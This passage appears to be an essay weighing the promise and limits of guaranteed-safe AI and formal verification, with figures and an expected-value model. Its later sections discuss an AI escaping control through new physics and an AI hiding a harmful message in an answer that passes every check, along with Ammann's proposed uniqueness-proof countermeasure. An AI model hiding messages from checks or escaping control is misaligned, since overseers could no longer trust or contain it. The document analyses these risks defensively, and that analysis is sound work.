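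The history of bridges supports their position. Dalrymple and colleagues report that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and that better theory later cut the rate to below 0.4 percent per decade. Engineers achieved this with approximate models and safety margins, without proving that any bridge would stand. The comparison is limited, though, because AI safety measures may face an adversary that searches for their weakest point, while bridges mostly face wind and traffic.

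In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, the physicist Max Tegmark argues that against a superintelligent opponent "trying is not enough". Tegmark and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro want systems in which the laws of physics make harm impossible, since no AI can break those laws. Like other supporters of guaranteed-safe AI, they would rely on a short proof checker to vet proofs too long for people to read.

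Tegmark's main demonstration used a small neural network that had learned to add binary numbers. An automated process extracted its method as Python code, and the researchers used Dafny to prove that the code adds any two numbers correctly. Tegmark calls it a toy example. The researchers knew what to prove because addition has a short definition, which a task such as giving good medical advice lacks.

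In the 2024 post *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson doubts that proofs will soon establish much about the physical world. Dickson discusses the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021 with formally checked software. The check covered bugs in the code but not the landing. About half of Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes about 20 percent of the risk to software. On those figures, perfect software would lower the failure rate only from about 50 percent to 40 percent.

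Biology is harder still. Tegmark and Omohundro proposed DNA synthesis machines that provably cannot make anything dangerous. Dickson replied that precisely predicting a new virus's effects would require simulating an entire human body for years. In 2022 a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells.

Ammann answers that safety does not require a precise prediction. A checker could compare each of the virus's proteins with each protein on the surface of human cells, and model only a patch of membrane 100 nanometres in radius. If no pair could let the virus in, the virus could not infect anyone. This test would also reject some useful gene therapies, because it over-approximates the danger.

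Ammann's reply makes the problem much smaller, but modelling all those pairs reliably would still be very hard. The reply also leaves out other routes to harm, such as somebody inserting the DNA directly into human cells, which Dickson had raised. A machine that made only sequences on an approved list could be verified without modelling the biology. Biologists would decide what went on the list, and proving that the machine kept to it would be ordinary software and hardware verification. Such a machine would be a useful byproduct, but it would protect only against people who have to use one.

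Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains the testing tool Hypothesis, raises different objections in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*:

- **Size.** Even a small language model has billions of weights, far more than verification tools can usefully handle. Proofs that treat the weights as exact real numbers would be irrelevant, because computers round them.
- **The world model.** Somebody still has to show that the model matches reality. Hatfield-Dodds would rather researchers spent that time asking directly what could go wrong.
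- **Competition.** An AI that only writes verified tools will lose to ordinary machine learning at the tasks machine learning does best. It is also easy to turn into an agent, because a user can ask it in a loop which action to take next.

The objection about size doesn't apply to the train's gatekeeper, which never examines the AI's weights. On the world model, Ammann argues that every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that in this one they are at least written down for others to check. That is an advantage, but the assumptions may still be wrong. For example, an analysis of Ariane 5's guidance software could have explicitly assumed Ariane 4's flight path, which Ariane 5 did not follow.

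Ammann largely concedes the point about competition by limiting the method to well-understood systems, such as electricity grids and supply chains, and excluding chatbots and problems that depend on what individual people do. Ammann also aims it at AI that is too dangerous to deal with directly but not capable enough to discover new physics and use it to escape.

Even within that range, an AI might hide a harmful message in an answer that passes every check. To limit this, Ammann would require a proof that the answer is the only acceptable one. The AI could then only give that answer or refuse, which carries one bit of information. If 1,000 answers were acceptable, its choice would carry about 10 bits. Many real tasks, such as writing a program, have so many acceptable answers that the limit would offer little protection.

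The two sceptics still value the byproducts. Hatfield-Dodds calls verification an important part of a portfolio and broadly favours using AI to write verified software. Dickson expects formal methods to make cars safer and the software in power plants more reliable. Ammann goes further, arguing that securing infrastructure would limit the havoc that people or AI systems could cause, giving society a better chance of managing more powerful AI. Ammann therefore favours an "anytime" portfolio, a mix of projects that offers the best available protection whenever the danger arrives.

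Proofs might also help with agreements between rivals. If two governments agreed to limit the computing power used to train AI, each could in principle prove that it had complied without revealing its designs. Dickson objects that a proof about a machine's blueprint doesn't show whether the actual machine matches it. Ammann proposes using tamper-resistant hardware and cryptography to connect the two, so this byproduct depends on another one, verified hardware.

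### Where the analogy with software may break

Programmers could usually define a crash or a division by zero, but many of the harms people fear from AI have no such definition. Dickson points out that a genuine photograph can mislead when presented out of context, so a specification that forbids false images would not forbid misinformation. Ammann proposes specifying forbidden states of a particular system instead of harm in general. For example, a grid operator can require that no line overheat. Such a specification is possible to write, but its guarantee covers only that system and leaves out harms that nobody can reduce to a list of states.

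Partial success may also help less against an attacker. Removing half the bugs from ordinary software roughly halves the trouble they cause, if the bugs are equally troublesome, but a determined attacker may need only one. Suppose each of a system's 100 components has an independent 10 percent chance of containing a flaw that would let an attacker take over, and that proof removes the flaw from any component it covers.

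| Components verified | Average number of flaws left | Chance that no flaw is left |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0.003% |
| 50 | 5 | 0.5% |
| 90 | 1 | 35% |
| 100 | 0 | 100% |

Verifying the first 50 components halves the number of flaws but barely helps against an attacker who can find every remaining one, because most of the protection comes from verifying the last ten. If Tegmark is right about the adversary, byproducts that cover part of a system could be worth very little until they cover nearly all of it.

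The table assumes that an attacker has unlimited time and needs only one flaw. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, argues more hopefully that securing only the parts people can define formally would substantially reduce what AI agents could exploit. The HACMS helicopter supports this, since it flew safely even with attackers inside one compartment of its software. Designers can therefore lower the threshold by putting proofs at the boundaries between components instead of spreading them evenly. Against attackers with limited skill or money, removing each flaw helps a little, as it does in ordinary software.

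Another difference is that formal methods had no deadline, and most of their byproducts took two decades or more to reach industry. Dickson predicted in 2024 that AI would help with proofs but would not help much with the hardest parts of verification, models and specifications, until it was superintelligent, which would be too late. The proofs of 2026 fit that forecast so far. Donaldson likewise warns that specifications need especially careful review when AI writes the proofs.

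Better provers might bring the deadline closer. Dalrymple expects ARIA's open-source toolkit to give AI companies difficult new tasks for training their models, and calls this a "win-win", since more capable models would make the toolkit more useful. That training could also make models more capable in general. *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026), a formal methods specialist's account of working with many AI agents, reports that machine-checked proof had become essential to productivity at AI speed. This is one unusually qualified person's experience, but if others find the same, verification will speed up AI-driven development, including the development of AI.

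Ammann does not expect AI that is good at formal methods to cause a sudden leap in capability, because the skills involved resemble those that models already have. ARIA's own reasoning in 2025 also implies that if AI companies would have built strong provers anyway, its tools bring dangerous systems forward only slightly. ARIA would then deserve only a little of the blame for those systems and only a little of the credit for the proofs that the provers write.

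### An illustrative calculation

A simple formula shows how these disagreements interact:

expected value = p × S + (1 − p) × B × t

Here p is the chance that the research fully succeeds in time, and S is the value of that success. B is the value of the byproducts if they come into use in time, and t is the chance that they do. The numbers below are illustrative, not estimates. Let S be 100, B be 10 and p be 2 percent. Suppose the deadline has a 10 percent chance of arriving each year, after which the byproducts no longer help. If they take L years to come into use, then t = 0.9ᴸ.

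The last column halves the value of the byproducts, assuming that half of that value would have come without the research, and subtracts 3 for the harm done by making AI more capable.

| Lag in years | Chance of arriving in time | Fallback payoff | Total with full success | Total after both deductions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 81% | 7.9 | 9.9 | 3.0 |
| 5 | 59% | 5.8 | 7.8 | 1.9 |
| 13 | 25% | 2.5 | 4.5 | 0.2 |
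| 20 | 12% | 1.2 | 3.2 | −0.4 |
| 32 | 3% | 0.3 | 2.3 | −0.8 |

The shortest of the nine historical lags was 13 years, and the median was 32. With a two-year lag, the fallback payoff provides about four fifths of the total before deductions. With a lag of about 15 years, it contributes as much as the chance of full success, and at 32 years it contributes very little. The case for guaranteed-safe AI can therefore rest on its byproducts only if they arrive much faster than those of formal methods did, or if the deadline is distant. If the chance of reaching the deadline were 3 percent a year instead of 10, byproducts with a 20-year lag would have a 54 percent chance of arriving in time.

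The disagreements are about different terms. Hatfield-Dodds and Dickson would put p close to zero, which removes about 2 from each total but leaves the fallback payoff almost unchanged. Tegmark's argument implies a low B, because partial protection may not stop a superhuman adversary. With a five-year lag, lowering B from 10 to 1 cuts the fallback payoff from 5.8 to 0.6, and most of the remaining value then comes from the small chance of full success. Dalrymple and colleagues would object to using a single p, since a proved limit on the probability of harm could be worth much more than the byproducts but much less than 100. With its new strategy, ARIA is trying to raise B and shorten the lag.

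The formula treats all byproducts alike, but they differ in how long they take to come into use and how much they depend on public research. AI companies are already verifying software, so those results could come into use soon, but ARIA would deserve little of the credit. Companies have less reason to build tools that help the public set acceptable levels of risk or help outsiders find mistakes in a specification. ARIA's money could make more difference there, but those tools are at an earlier stage and need institutions to adopt them, so they are more likely to arrive too late.
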